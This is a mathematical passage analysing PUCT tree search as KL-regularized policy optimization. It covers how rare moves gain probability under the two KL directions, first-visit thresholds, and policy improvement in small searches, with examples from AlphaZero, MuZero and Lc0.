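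$$1 = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\lambda}{\alpha - q_a} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{\alpha - \bar q} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \alpha \ge \bar q + \lambda$$

An action whose value exceeds $\bar q$ by some $d$ smaller than $\lambda$ therefore becomes at most $\lambda/(\lambda - d)$ times as likely. This bound grows without limit as $d$ approaches $\lambda$ and does not apply to larger $d$. The gap $d$ can easily reach $\lambda$, because with $c = 1.25$ and 18 actions $\lambda$ never exceeds 0.15, while the search that Grill and colleagues describe rescales its values so that the lowest in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1.

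### The two-move example, solved

The usual move had a prior of 0.99 and a value of 0.5, and the rare move 0.01 and 0.6. Take $\lambda = 0.05$ and write $u$ for $\alpha - 0.6$. The two probabilities must sum to one:

$$\frac{0.0005}{u} + \frac{0.0495}{u + 0.1} = 1 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad u^2 + 0.05\,u - 0.00005 = 0$$

The positive root is $u \approx 0.00098$, so the rare move gets $0.0005/0.00098$, or about 51%. Under the policy-to-prior KL with the same weight, the optimum is the softmax. The rare move's prior grows by the factor $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2$ relative to the usual move's, which gives

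$$\frac{0.01\,e^2}{0.99 + 0.01\,e^2} = \frac{0.0739}{1.0639} \approx 0.069$$

or about 7%.

The results differ because each divergence mainly penalizes a different part of the change. Raising the rare move from 1% to 51% adds 0.050 to the expected value. The prior-to-policy KL of that change is 0.66, which gives a penalty of 0.033 at this weight, less than the gain. This penalty comes from halving the usual move's probability; the rare move's own term is slightly negative. The policy-to-prior KL of the same change is 1.66, which gives a penalty of 0.083, more than the gain. This penalty comes from the rare move's term, $0.51 \log 51 \approx 2.0$.

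### When the prior of the good move goes to zero

For a general prior $p$ on the rare move and a general value gap $g$ in its favour, the same steps give

$$u^2 + (g - \lambda)\,u - \lambda p g = 0$$

As $p$ goes to zero, the last term vanishes. If $g$ is larger than $\lambda$, the positive root goes to zero with it. The usual move's share, $\lambda(1-p)/(u+g)$, then tends to $\lambda/g$, and the rare move's share tends to

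$$1 - \frac{\lambda}{g}$$

If $g$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the root tends to $\lambda - g$ instead, and the rare move's share goes to zero. Under the softmax, the share goes to zero however large the gap is.

| Prior of the rare move | Share at the PUCT optimum | Multiple of the prior | Share under the softmax | Multiple of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.5% | 5.9 | 45.1% | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 51.0% | 51 | 6.9% | 6.9 |
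| 0.001 | 50.1% | 501 | 0.73% | 7.3 |
| 0.000001 | 50.0% | 500,000 | 0.00074% | 7.4 |

(The gap is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.05 throughout.)

So a move with a prior probability of one in a million gets half the probability for an estimated advantage of 0.1. When the prior is tiny, giving the move a share $z$ adds a penalty of about $-\lambda \log(1-z)$, which depends only on how much probability the usual move loses. The penalty grows at a rate of $\lambda/(1-z)$, starting at $\lambda$, while the expected value grows at a constant rate $g$. If $g$ exceeds $\lambda$, the optimum is where the two rates are equal. Even a prior of exactly zero would not exclude the move, because the prior-to-policy KL would then have no term for it, whereas the policy-to-prior KL would be infinite if the policy gave the move any probability.

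The two-move case also describes groups of moves with equal values. The priors of such moves are all scaled by the same factor, so a hundred rare moves with the same value behave together like one move with their combined prior. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar reduction, sorting a language model's answers into correct and incorrect ones and solving for the total probability of the correct ones. In its proof, the prior-to-policy KL diverges as that total approaches 0 or 1, so the optimum lies strictly in between. Neither group can vanish, but a group whose probability starts near 0 can still end up near 1.

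### The cap that the softmax has

Under the policy-to-prior KL, the ratio of new to old probability is $e^{q_a/\lambda}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{q_b/\lambda}$ under the prior. An average lies between the smallest and the largest of its terms, so

$$e^{-R/\lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} \;\le\; e^{R/\lambda}$$

In the example the cap is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which the last column of the table approaches. The cap holds for every prior, however small.

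| Penalty | Floor on the ratio | Cap on the ratio | With $R/\lambda = 2$ | With $R/\lambda = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prior-to-policy KL (PUCT) | $1/(1 + R/\lambda)$ | 1/prior | at least 0.33 | at least 0.048 |
| policy-to-prior KL (softmax) | $e^{-R/\lambda}$ | $e^{R/\lambda}$ | 0.14 to 7.4 | 0.000000002 to 485 million |

In the last column, the softmax can multiply an action's prior by up to 485 million, so the cap restrains only actions with a prior below one in 485 million. The cap is therefore useful only while the penalty weight is not small compared with the range of values. PUCT's floor weakens much less as the weight falls.

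Which penalty is stricter therefore depends on what one fears. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), on training language models with checkable answers, works out how large a value gap is enough for the softmax to give the best strategy a probability of $1-\epsilon$. With two options and a prior of $p$ on the better one, the condition is

$$g \;\ge\; \lambda \log\frac{(1-p)(1-\epsilon)}{p\,\epsilon}$$

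Under the softmax with $\lambda = 0.05$, a move with a prior of 0.01 needs a gap of 0.23 to reach a share of one half, and a one-in-a-million move needs 0.69. Solving PUCT's closed form for the same share gives a gap of $2\lambda(1-2p)$, which never exceeds 0.1. To reach a share of 99%, however, a move with a prior of 0.01 needs a gap of 0.46 under the softmax but 4.95 under PUCT's penalty, far more than a scale from 0 to 1 allows. *All Work And No Play* argues against the policy-to-prior KL because a finite gap lets training collapse onto one strategy despite the penalty.

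*$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives a general formula that explains the difference. For an f-divergence with a suitable function $f$, the ratio of new to old probability is found by subtracting a constant from the value, dividing by $\lambda$, and applying the inverse of $f'$. For the policy-to-prior KL, that inverse is an exponential, which is finite at every value. For PUCT's penalty, it is a reciprocal, which becomes infinite when the value reaches $\alpha$. Pearson's divergence, with $f(x) = (x-1)^2$, makes the ratio a linear function of the value, cut off at zero. The ratio can't exceed $1 + R/(2\lambda)$ but can be zero, and in the two-move example the rare move gets 2%.

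### Two divergences under one name

When $\lambda$ is much larger than the value differences, the direction of the KL penalty hardly matters, because both optima are approximately $\pi_\theta(a)\,(1 + (q_a - \bar q)/\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the rare move gets 1.11% under one penalty and 1.10% under the other. Describing tree search as "staying close to the prior" is then accurate for either direction. Once value gaps exceed $\lambda$, the description is no longer accurate for both.

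Papers use "close" and "reverse KL" for both directions of the KL. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) describes the usual aim of fine-tuning as staying "close" to the original model and names the reverse KL as the default, meaning the policy-to-prior KL. Weichart writes that PUCT's penalty keeps the policy close to the prior and also calls it a reverse KL, but means the prior-to-policy KL. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), Oren, Vadocz and colleagues credit PUCT and the work of Grill and colleagues with inspiring the use of the softmax in tree search, but don't mention that PUCT's own optimum has a different form.

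A training run can report the policy-to-prior KL while using the gradient of the prior-to-policy KL. Many training frameworks estimate the policy-to-prior KL with a formula called k3, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). The estimate is correct on average, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that differentiating it with the sampled token held fixed yields, on average, the gradient of the prior-to-policy KL.

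*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "KL-regularized search" for both ordinary tree search and piKL-hedge, the algorithm it introduces for games with simultaneous moves. It cites Grill and colleagues for the view that ordinary tree search is KL-regularized towards its prior. piKL-hedge penalizes the policy-to-prior KL, and the paper proves that, in the long run, this KL is at most a constant divided by the penalty weight for the final policy. The PUCT optimum has no such bound that is independent of the prior. In the two-move example, its policy-to-prior KL is 1.66 at a prior of 0.01 and about 6.2 at one in a million, and it keeps growing as the prior shrinks.

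Jacob and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the KL directions are opposite. They chose theirs because it was easier to analyze and implement, and they report that the exact form was not critical in their uses. This is credible for their setting but is little evidence about very unlikely actions, because their search in the board game Diplomacy considers only the most likely actions, at most 30 per player. That excludes most unlikely actions whatever the penalty.

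Experiments on language models conflict on which direction of the KL restricts a policy more. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that penalizing the KL from the old policy to the new one made learning steadier but lowered final performance, which it attributes to excessive caution. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also got better results from the policy-to-prior KL, on mathematics problems. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the reverse and calls the prior-to-policy form much softer, because it penalizes a policy only for discarding plausible options. A penalty that sets a floor on an option's probability but no cap could produce either result, depending on whether a task rewards abandoning old behaviors or adopting new ones, and final scores can't separate these two effects.

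### The search has to visit a move first

The 51% is the rare move's probability at the optimum when its value is 0.6, but the search has to visit the move to get that value. Until then the move's value is set to the lowest value on the scale, so $\bar q \ge q_a$. The bound $\alpha \ge \bar q + \lambda$ then gives $\alpha - q_a \ge \lambda$, and the optimum gives the move no more than its prior probability. Without the extra counts, an action that the search never visits has a zero share of the visits.

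The search may visit the rare move late or not at all, depending on the prior and the number of simulations, and the visit counts then lag behind the optimum. If the move gets its first visit on simulation 40 of 50, it ends with at most 11 of the 50 visits, or 22%, whatever its value. The finite algorithm can therefore be much more conservative than the optimum it approaches.

This reply even provides the missing cap for the search of Frankston and Howard, because that search allots simulations in proportion to the prior, with random rounding, and drops actions that get none. With $N$ simulations, one of which goes to the root, an action with a small prior $p$ receives a simulation with probability $p(N-1)$. Its final probability is at most one, so its average probability over repeated searches is at most $N-1$ times the prior. With 50 simulations, a one-in-a-million move receives a simulation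 in about one search in 20,000, but in that search it can still receive half the probability or more.

The protection depends on the search having no other source of values and on the program acting by visit counts. If the program acts on the exact optimum instead, a single visit is enough for the jump to 51%. In one agent from *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, the network also predicts a value for each action, including those the search has not tried, so a mistaken prediction can raise an action's probability before any simulation has tried it. That agent uses a form of the softmax, which still limits the increase.

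## How closeness to the prior changes with the number of simulations

The number of simulations affects both the strength of the penalty for leaving the prior and whether the search ever tries a rare move. The usual account covers only the penalty and is right for long searches. In this account, the penalty's weight falls like $1/\sqrt N$, so a short search should stay near the prior and a long one should follow the values. Frankston and Howard write the weight as $C/\sqrt N$, and *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* describes $\lambda_N$ as a decreasing function of $N$. When there are fewer simulations than actions, however, $\lambda_N$ as Grill and colleagues define it grows with $N$, and the rule for trying an action the first time is mostly what keeps rare moves out of the policy.

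### The weight rises before it falls

Differentiating the weight $\lambda_N = c\sqrt N/(|A|+N)$ with respect to $N$ gives

$$\frac{d\lambda_N}{dN} = \frac{c\,(|A| - N)}{2\sqrt N\,(|A|+N)^2}$$

which is positive until $N$ reaches $|A|$ and negative afterwards. The peak is $c/(2\sqrt{|A|})$. With 35 actions, roughly the number of legal moves in a typical chess position, the figures are:

| Simulations $N$ | $\lambda_N/c$, with the extra counts | $1/\sqrt N$ | Tracking bound |
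|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 1.000 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.316 | 0.76 |
| 35 | 0.085 | 0.169 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.074 | 0.100 | 0.25 |
| 800 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.04 |

(The tracking bound is $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, the most by which a visit share can miss a target that stays constant.)

The rise comes entirely from the extra count that the visit distribution includes for each action. Without the extra counts, an action's share is $n_a/N$, and for an action with many visits the PUCT bonus is close to the ratio of prior to share, multiplied by a weight of $c/\sqrt N$. This weight is exactly $1 + |A|/N$ times as large as the weight with the extra counts. With 35 actions, that factor is 1.04 after 800 simulations and 36 after one.

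Grill and colleagues say that they add the extra counts for convenience and lose no generality, and Weichart says the same. This is true for the choice of the next action, because the visit share and the weight change together and the PUCT score stays the same. But the regularized optimum changes. Suppose the search has visited one of 35 actions once. That action has a prior of 0.3 and a value of 0.5, the other actions still have a value of zero, and $c$ is 1.25. With the extra counts, the weight is $\lambda_N$, the optimum gives the visited action 95%, and the action's share of the visits is 6%. Without them, the weight is $c/\sqrt N$, the optimum gives the action 40%, and its actual share of the visits is 100%.

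The number of actions doesn't appear in the PUCT formula, so adding actions that have almost no prior probability changes $\lambda_N$ without changing what the search does. MuZero's search includes such actions below the root, where it doesn't mask illegal moves because, as Schrittwieser and colleagues explain, the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur. The network of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, has outputs for 1,862 moves. Counting all of them in $|A|$, instead of 35 legal ones, lowers $\lambda_N/c$ after 800 visits from 0.034 to 0.011.

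The rise in $\lambda_N$ therefore changes the moves of a program that samples from the regularized optimum, but not those of a program that acts on visit counts. On a game with 18 actions, $\lambda_N/c$ is 0.097 with 5 simulations and 0.104 with 50, so the exact optimum is regularized slightly less strongly toward the prior in the shorter search.

### The tracking bound at small N

The tracking bound is least useful when there are few simulations. After 10 simulations with 35 actions, an action's share could be off by as much as 0.76 under the bound. The bound falls to 0.05 after 645 simulations with 35 actions, and after about 6,900 on an empty Go board. With AlphaZero's usual 800 simulations, the bound for the empty Go board is 0.31.

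Another problem is that the extra counts make the smoothed distribution uniform before any search, rather than equal to the prior. Suppose the prior gives one move 90% and divides the rest among 34 others. The uniform distribution gives that favourite 3%. If the first 10 visits all go to it, the smoothed distribution gives it 11/45, or 24%. The smoothed distribution is moving towards the prior during these early visits, but it is still so far away that an agent sampling from it would play mostly at random.

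Programs act on the plain visit counts, which have a different defect. When $N$ is smaller than $|A|$, some actions have no visits, so the acting policy gives them zero probability. If the prior gives any of them a positive probability, the prior-to-policy KL, which is the divergence that PUCT implies, is infinite. With a softmax prior, which gives every action a positive probability, this happens in every search with fewer simulations than actions.

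Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, is a measure that stays finite. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For a small search, the total variation between the visit shares and the prior is at least the total prior probability of the actions the search never tried.

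*Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) notes that budgets of tens to hundreds of evaluations are far too small for the convergence guarantees that bandit theory gives for UCT, the older rule without a prior.

### When an untried action gets its first visit

PUCT itself settles which actions a small search considers. Let an untried action have prior $p$ and a provisional value $q_0$, and let $b$ be any action the search has tried. The untried action wins the next visit only if its score beats the score of every such $b$:

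$$q_0 + c\,p\sqrt N \;>\; q_b + c\,\pi_\theta(b)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n_b}$$

Dividing by $c\sqrt N$ gives

$$p \;>\; \frac{q_b - q_0}{c\sqrt N} + \frac{\pi_\theta(b)}{1+n_b}$$

If one action has nearly all of the prior and has received all the visits so far, the last term is close to $1/(N+1)$. With $g$ for the value gap $q_b - q_0$, the threshold is then about

$$p \;\gtrsim\; \frac{g}{c\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

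With $c = 1.25$ and a gap of 0.3, an untried action needs a prior of about 0.17 to be tried after 10 simulations, 0.034 after 100 and 0.010 after 800. Untried actions share a provisional value, so the search tries them in order of prior, highest first.

The threshold is approximate because visits usually spread over several actions, which lowers the last term. In the earlier four-action example, where D had a prior of 0.1 and the best action had a value of 0.55, the approximation puts D's first visit at simulation 38, but PUCT visits D at simulation 32.

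The term $1/(N+1)$ would be there even if all actions had equal values. PUCT would then pick the action with the largest $\pi_\theta(a)/(1+n_a)$. This is the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to turn votes into parliamentary seats, with priors as votes and simulations as seats. A move with a small prior gets no visits in a search with few simulations, just as a party with a small share of the vote gets no seats in a small parliament.

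The value gap is a second and often much larger obstacle to a move's first visit. For small priors, the number of simulations before that visit grows like $(g/(cp))^2$. The rare move from the two-move example had a prior of 0.01. Until it is visited, its value is set to zero, which is 0.5 below that of the usual move, and its first visit comes after about 1,800 simulations. With a prior of one in a million, the first visit would come after about 160 billion simulations, which would take 23 days at AlphaZero's speed of 80,000 positions per second. At the penalty weight of that example, the regularized optimum would give either move about half the probability once its value of 0.6 was known, but a search of 50 or 800 simulations ends before it visits either one.

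### What value an untried action has

The 23-day figure depends on the convention for the starting value of untried actions. If they start with the same value as the tried ones, so that $g$ is zero, the one-in-a-million move gets its first visit after about a million simulations, which take 12.5 seconds.

| Value gap $g$ | Prior needed at $N=10$ | at $N=100$ | at $N=800$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
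| 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| −0.2 | 0.040 | any | any |

(With $c = 1.25$ and values from 0 to 1.)

MuZero gives each untried move a starting value of zero, which is the value of a loss in board games, where Schrittwieser and colleagues assume values between 0 and 1. Grill and colleagues use the lowest value found anywhere in the tree, which becomes zero after the search rescales its values.

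Sources disagree about the value AlphaZero gives to unvisited moves. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* states that it is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means a draw. Lc0 (2018), a blog post about the AlphaZero paper, reported that it is −1, a loss. A loss is more likely, since MuZero kept AlphaZero's search choices for board games and uses a scale on which 0 is the lowest value. In an even position, the row for a gap of 0.5 applies if the value is a loss, and the row for a gap of 0 applies if it is a draw.

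Lc0 estimates the value of an untried move by taking the value of the parent position and subtracting an amount that depends on the combined prior of the moves already tried. This keeps the gap between tried and untried moves small in good and bad positions alike. According to the primer, untried moves are probably worse than tried ones because they have lower priors, and the lower the prior, the worse the move is likely to be. Other programs give untried moves the average value of the tried ones.

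If untried moves have too high a value for the position, a move no longer needs any prior to be tried. Suppose the side to move is losing and every tried move is worth 0.3, but untried moves count as draws, worth 0.5. The gap is −0.2, and after about 40 simulations even a move with a prior of zero outranks every tried one. *What the FPU?* (2024), a blog post about a program that plays five in a row, reports this pattern. Whenever the second player was to move, the search had hundreds of moves with about one visit each. ("FPU" stands for first play urgency, the usual name for the value of an untried move.) The post attributes this to giving untried moves a value of zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

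The value that the program assigns to unvisited moves therefore partly determines which moves with low prior probability a small search examines. If that value is pessimistic, the search leaves these moves out. If it is the value of a draw, the same search may try all of them when the side to move is losing, and each then has a value estimate that can lead to more visits.

### Towards the prior and away again

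A small example shows how the distance from the prior changes over a whole search. Four moves, A to D, have priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with $c = 1.25$ and untried moves valued at zero. The search visits A first. In one version every move is worth 0.5, and in the other D is worth 0.9 instead.

| Simulations | Visits if all moves are equal | Total variation from the prior | Visits if D is worth 0.9 | Total variation from the prior |
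|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 9, 7, 4, 0 | 0.10 | 9, 7, 4, 0 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 20, 15, 10, 5 | 0 | 14, 10, 7, 19 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0 | 14, 10, 7, 69 | 0.59 |

After five simulations, A has 80% of the visits, although there is no evidence that it is better than B, C or D. It leads because its estimated value is above zero, while untried moves count as zero. More simulations then bring the visit shares closer to the prior, and if the moves are equally good, the shares eventually match it. If D is better, the search detects this at visit 32 and gives D every visit for the next hundred or so. By 800 simulations, D has about 90% of the visits.

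In this example the policy is further from the prior after 5 simulations than after 50, whichever version is true. Total variation measures the size of a departure from the prior, but not which moves gain probability. After 5 simulations the extra probability is on the move the prior already preferred, while after 100 it is on the move the prior considered least likely, because one estimate was high. A claim that small searches stay close to the prior holds much better for shifts toward moves the prior considered unlikely, which are the shifts that matter to someone worried about mistaken values.

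### A bound from the value gained

The regularized optimum, unlike the visit counts, obeys a simple bound. Since $\bar\pi$ maximizes value minus penalty, it does at least as well on that objective as the prior, which pays no penalty:

$$\sum_a q_a\,\bar\pi(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\bar\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_a q_a\,\pi_\theta(a)$$

Let $G$ be the gain in expected estimated value, the sum on the left minus the sum on the right. Rearranging gives

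$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\bar\pi) \;\le\; \frac{G}{\lambda}$$

Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL, in either direction. Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_\theta, \bar\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{G}{2\lambda}}$$

Total variation never exceeds 1, so this bound is uninformative once the gain reaches $2\lambda$. With 35 actions and $c = 1.25$, $\lambda_N$ peaks at 0.106, so the bound is uninformative for every number of simulations if the gain is above 0.21. At a gain of 0.2, the bound is just below 1 even where $\lambda_N$ peaks.

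The numbers are more informative for a very small gain of 0.02. Adding the tracking error extends the result from the optimum to the visit distribution with extra counts. The tracking bound also limits the total variation distance from a constant target, because at most $|A|-1$ actions can exceed their targets, each by at most one count.

| Simulations | $\lambda_N$ | Bound on the KL | Bound on the total variation of the optimum | Tracking bound | Sum of the last two |
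|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 1.09 |
| 35 | 0.106 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 800 | 0.042 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

For 1 and 10 simulations the sum exceeds 1, so the theory doesn't constrain the visit distribution. The sum reaches its minimum of about 0.49 near 350 simulations. So even when the search's estimated improvement in expected value is only 0.02, the guarantee allows it to move about half the probability. The sum also isn't a strict guarantee for a real search, because the tracking bound requires a constant target.

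The visit counts can violate the bound if $\lambda_N$ is replaced with the larger weight $c/\sqrt N$, which would make the bound much stronger for small searches. In the four-move example after five simulations, the moves have values of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. No policy can gain more than 0.15 over the prior, so with the weight $1.25/\sqrt 5 = 0.56$ the optimum's total variation from the prior is at most 0.37. The visit shares have a total variation of 0.40 from the prior.

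The floor from the previous section gives a bound that is never vacuous. If every action keeps at least $\lambda/(\lambda+R)$ of its prior, where $R$ is the range of the values, the prior can lose at most the remaining fraction:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_\theta, \bar\pi) \;\le\; \frac{R}{\lambda+R}$$

In the two-move example with $\lambda = 0.05$, the optimum moves 0.50 of the probability for a gain of 0.05. The Pinsker form allows 0.71 and the floor allows 0.67. Both bounds are correct and fairly close to the actual 0.50, but they limit only how much probability moves, not which action receives it, since the prior-to-policy KL has a floor and no useful cap.

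### Settings that move the policy at a fixed number of simulations

The distance from the prior depends on several settings besides the number of simulations, so two programs that both run 50 simulations can differ more from each other than one program does between 50 and 200.

Doubling the exploration constant $c$ halves the value term in the first-visit threshold, just as quadrupling $N$ would, so either change makes the search try more moves, including rarer ones. But doubling $c$ also doubles the penalty weight, which keeps the visit shares closer to the prior, whereas quadrupling $N$ in a long search halves that weight and lets the shares move further from the prior.

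MuZero's slowly growing $c$ is $1.25 + \log((N + 19653)/19652)$. At a million visits, $c$ is about 5.2, four times its starting value, so the weight $c/\sqrt N$ is 0.0052 instead of the 0.00125 that a constant $c$ would give. Lc0's developers had noticed the need for something like this before AlphaZero's rule became known, because with a constant $c$ and a very large number of nodes, the engine would get stuck on one move.

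Only the size of the values relative to $c$ matters, so changing the value scale also changes how much the search explores. A program that scores games from −1 to 1 has value gaps twice as large as one that scores them from 0 to 1, so it needs a $c$ twice as large to make the same choices.

Rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1, as MuZero does, can magnify small differences. If the raw estimates run from 0.50 to 0.52, a difference of 0.02 becomes a difference of 1. With 50 simulations and $c = 1.25$, the prior an untried action needs to be selected then rises from about 0.02 to as much as 0.13. Once the search has tried the actions, tiny differences in value outweigh the penalty for departing from the prior. Small searches are especially prone to this because the range comes from only a few evaluations.

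Compressing the values has the opposite effect. In the searches that *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* studies, reward shaping compresses the scores into a narrow range. The exploration bonus then dominates, all nodes look about equally promising, and the tree grows wide and shallow.

Temperature acts after the search has finished. In the version of the four-move example where all moves are equal, the visit shares after 50 simulations match the prior exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, the policy is 0.13 away from the prior in total variation, and at 0.25 it is 0.32 away. Lc0 plays the move with the most visits, which puts it 0.6 away. The values cause none of this shift, which is entirely towards moves with higher prior probability. If the search wrongly favours a move, the same step makes that move even more likely. For example, D's 69% after 100 simulations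 becomes 93% at a temperature of 0.5.

Root noise changes the prior itself during training. If noise makes up a quarter of the root's prior, a move that the network gives 0.1% can start the search with up to 25%, well above the first-visit threshold for 10 simulations in the example with a gap of 0.3. The noise applies only at the root, so rare moves deeper in the tree keep their low priors.

Running simulations in parallel also changes small searches. To fill a batch, the program must choose several leaves before it has the value of any of them. The standard remedy is a "virtual loss", which temporarily counts each pending visit as a loss to steer the next selections towards other moves. According to the primer, Lc0 instead raises the visit count without changing the value. This selects more reasonable positions but is worse at avoiding collisions, where several pending visits end at the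 same node. With a batch of 32 and 50 simulations in total, most selections use incomplete information, and the choice of remedy affects which moves they reach.

A search can also control the distance from the prior directly. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) computes the softmax optimum at the root, weighting the policy-to-prior KL by a fixed temperature $\tau$. More simulations improve the value estimates but don't weaken this penalty. When the agent samples from that optimum, any action's probability can therefore still increase by at most a factor of $e^{R/\tau}$. At evaluation time the agent takes the most probable action instead, so the cap doesn't limit what it plays.

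### Few, comparable and many simulations

When $N$ is far below $|A|$, the search tries only a handful of actions, in order of prior probability, and can use values to shift probability only among them. The tracking bound is then too loose to rule out much. If untried actions have a low provisional value, the policy is a truncated prior with most of its weight on the one or two actions with the highest prior probability. Such a search can be far from the prior in total variation and still almost never play a move with very low prior probability.

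Actions with moderate priors start to get their first visits around $N = |A|$. With a gap of 0.3 and $c = 1.25$, an action with a prior of 0.05 gets its first visit at visit 57. If it then looks better than every other action, it can take all the remaining visits, which is 44% of a search of 100 simulations and 93% of a search of 800. The penalty does little to prevent this if the value advantage exceeds $\lambda_N$, which peaks at 0.106 with 35 actions, so the late start is what limits the action's share.

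When $N$ is far above $|A|$, the two definitions of the weight agree, the counts are close to the optimum, and the usual $1/\sqrt N$ account is accurate. After 10,000 simulations with 35 actions, $\lambda_N$ is about 0.0125. A value deficit of 0.1 can then reduce an action to about a ninth of its prior probability.

The number of actions is only a rough guide to the boundaries between regimes, because the first-visit threshold depends on the priors. If the network puts 99% of the probability on three of the 362 legal moves on a Go board, 50 simulations can explore those three well while leaving the rest untried.

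A single search also contains all three regimes at different depths. If every position has 35 equally likely moves and the search uses Frankston and Howard's fixed split, 1,003 simulations at the root leave about 29 for each move and fewer than one for each reply. The values at the root therefore come from positions where the search has hardly gone beyond the network's first guess.

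## When a small search improves on its prior

A search can stay close to its prior and still choose worse actions than the prior would. Policy improvement is the condition that rules this out. Let $q(a)$ be the true value of action $a$, and let $A$ be the action the program plays when the search ends. In the definition that Danihelka and colleagues use, the search produces a policy improvement if

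$$\mathbb{E}[q(A)] \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,q(a)$$

The left side averages over any randomness in the search, and the right side is what the program would get by sampling from the prior. The condition allows equality, so a program that ignores its search and follows the prior meets it.

The inequality doesn't include a policy's distance from the prior. In the two-move example, the rare move has a prior of 0.01 and a value of 0.6. Always playing it moves 99% of the probability and raises the expected value from 0.501 to 0.6. Never playing it moves only 1% of the probability but lowers the expected value to 0.5, so this policy is not an improvement, although it is much closer to the prior.

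The condition applies to a single state, and $q(a)$ usually means the value of taking action $a$ and then following the prior. A policy that meets the condition in every state is at least as good as the prior over the whole task, by a standard theorem of reinforcement learning. The inequality uses the true values, so the guarantees below assume that the search learns the correct value of each action it tries.

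### How two simulations can make play worse

Danihelka and colleagues show with an example that searching the most likely actions first can do worse than following the prior. Three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the prior gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Following the prior yields 0.2 on average. A program with two simulations that tries the two most likely actions and plays the better one always gets 0.

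PUCT fails in the same way here. The first two actions return zero and the untried one counts as zero, so only the prior and visit counts determine which action the search tries next. It visits the first action, the second, the first again, and then the third. If the program acts on visit counts with no extra counts added, its expected value is 0 after two or three simulations. After four it is 0.25, which is the first improvement on the prior.

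| What the program does with two simulations | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ignores them and follows the prior | 0.20 |
| Plays the better of the two likeliest actions | 0 |
| Samples from PUCT's plain visit counts | 0 |
| Samples from the regularized optimum | 0.20 |
| Draws two actions from the prior, repeats allowed, and plays the better | 0.36 |
| Draws two different actions from the prior and plays the better | 0.49 |

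The regularized optimum avoids the loss because all its value estimates are zero, which leaves the prior unchanged. In other cases it can do worse than the prior. Suppose the true values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the prior's expected value is 0.60. With $c = 1.25$, PUCT uses both simulations on the first action, and the other two keep their provisional value of zero. The optimum then cuts the third action's probability from 20% to about 10%, and the expected value falls to 0.55. The search measured the first action's value correctly, so the loss comes from treating the untried actions as worthless.

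AlphaZero's root noise doesn't guarantee improvement either. Danihelka and colleagues point out that the noise can make the network's policy worse if it was already optimal.

### Replacing the visit counts with the exact optimum

In 2020, *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* tested whether the exact optimum works better than the visit counts that approximate it. Besides the lag described earlier, Grill and colleagues had two other reasons to expect that it would. First, visit shares are coarse. After five simulations, an action's plain share can be 0 or 0.2 but nothing in between. Second, when the network trains on visit counts, its targets improve only for actions the search has tried.

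The experiments used the optimum in three places. The ACT variant samples the program's move from the optimum at the root. SEARCH samples actions from the optimum at every node inside the tree, in place of the PUCT rule. LEARN trains the policy network to predict the optimum. ALL combines the three. The baseline was a scaled-down MuZero with smaller networks. Grill and colleagues tuned its settings on Ms. Pacman and used the same settings for the variants, which if anything favours the baseline.

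MuZero and ALL were each trained eight times at each simulation budget on Ms. Pacman, which has at most 18 actions. Both scored lower with 5 simulations than with 50. With 5, ALL learned faster and reached a much higher score than MuZero. With 50, ALL scored only slightly higher. The gap closed at about 24 simulations, or 1.3 per action. ALL's scores also varied less from run to run.

The ablation switched on one change at a time. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from LEARN, and the other changes added little. This fits the argument that coarse visit counts make poor training targets. With 50 simulations, neither LEARN nor ACT made a noticeable difference, and most of ALL's advantage came from SEARCH. Grill and colleagues suggest that this is because deeper nodes receive few simulations.

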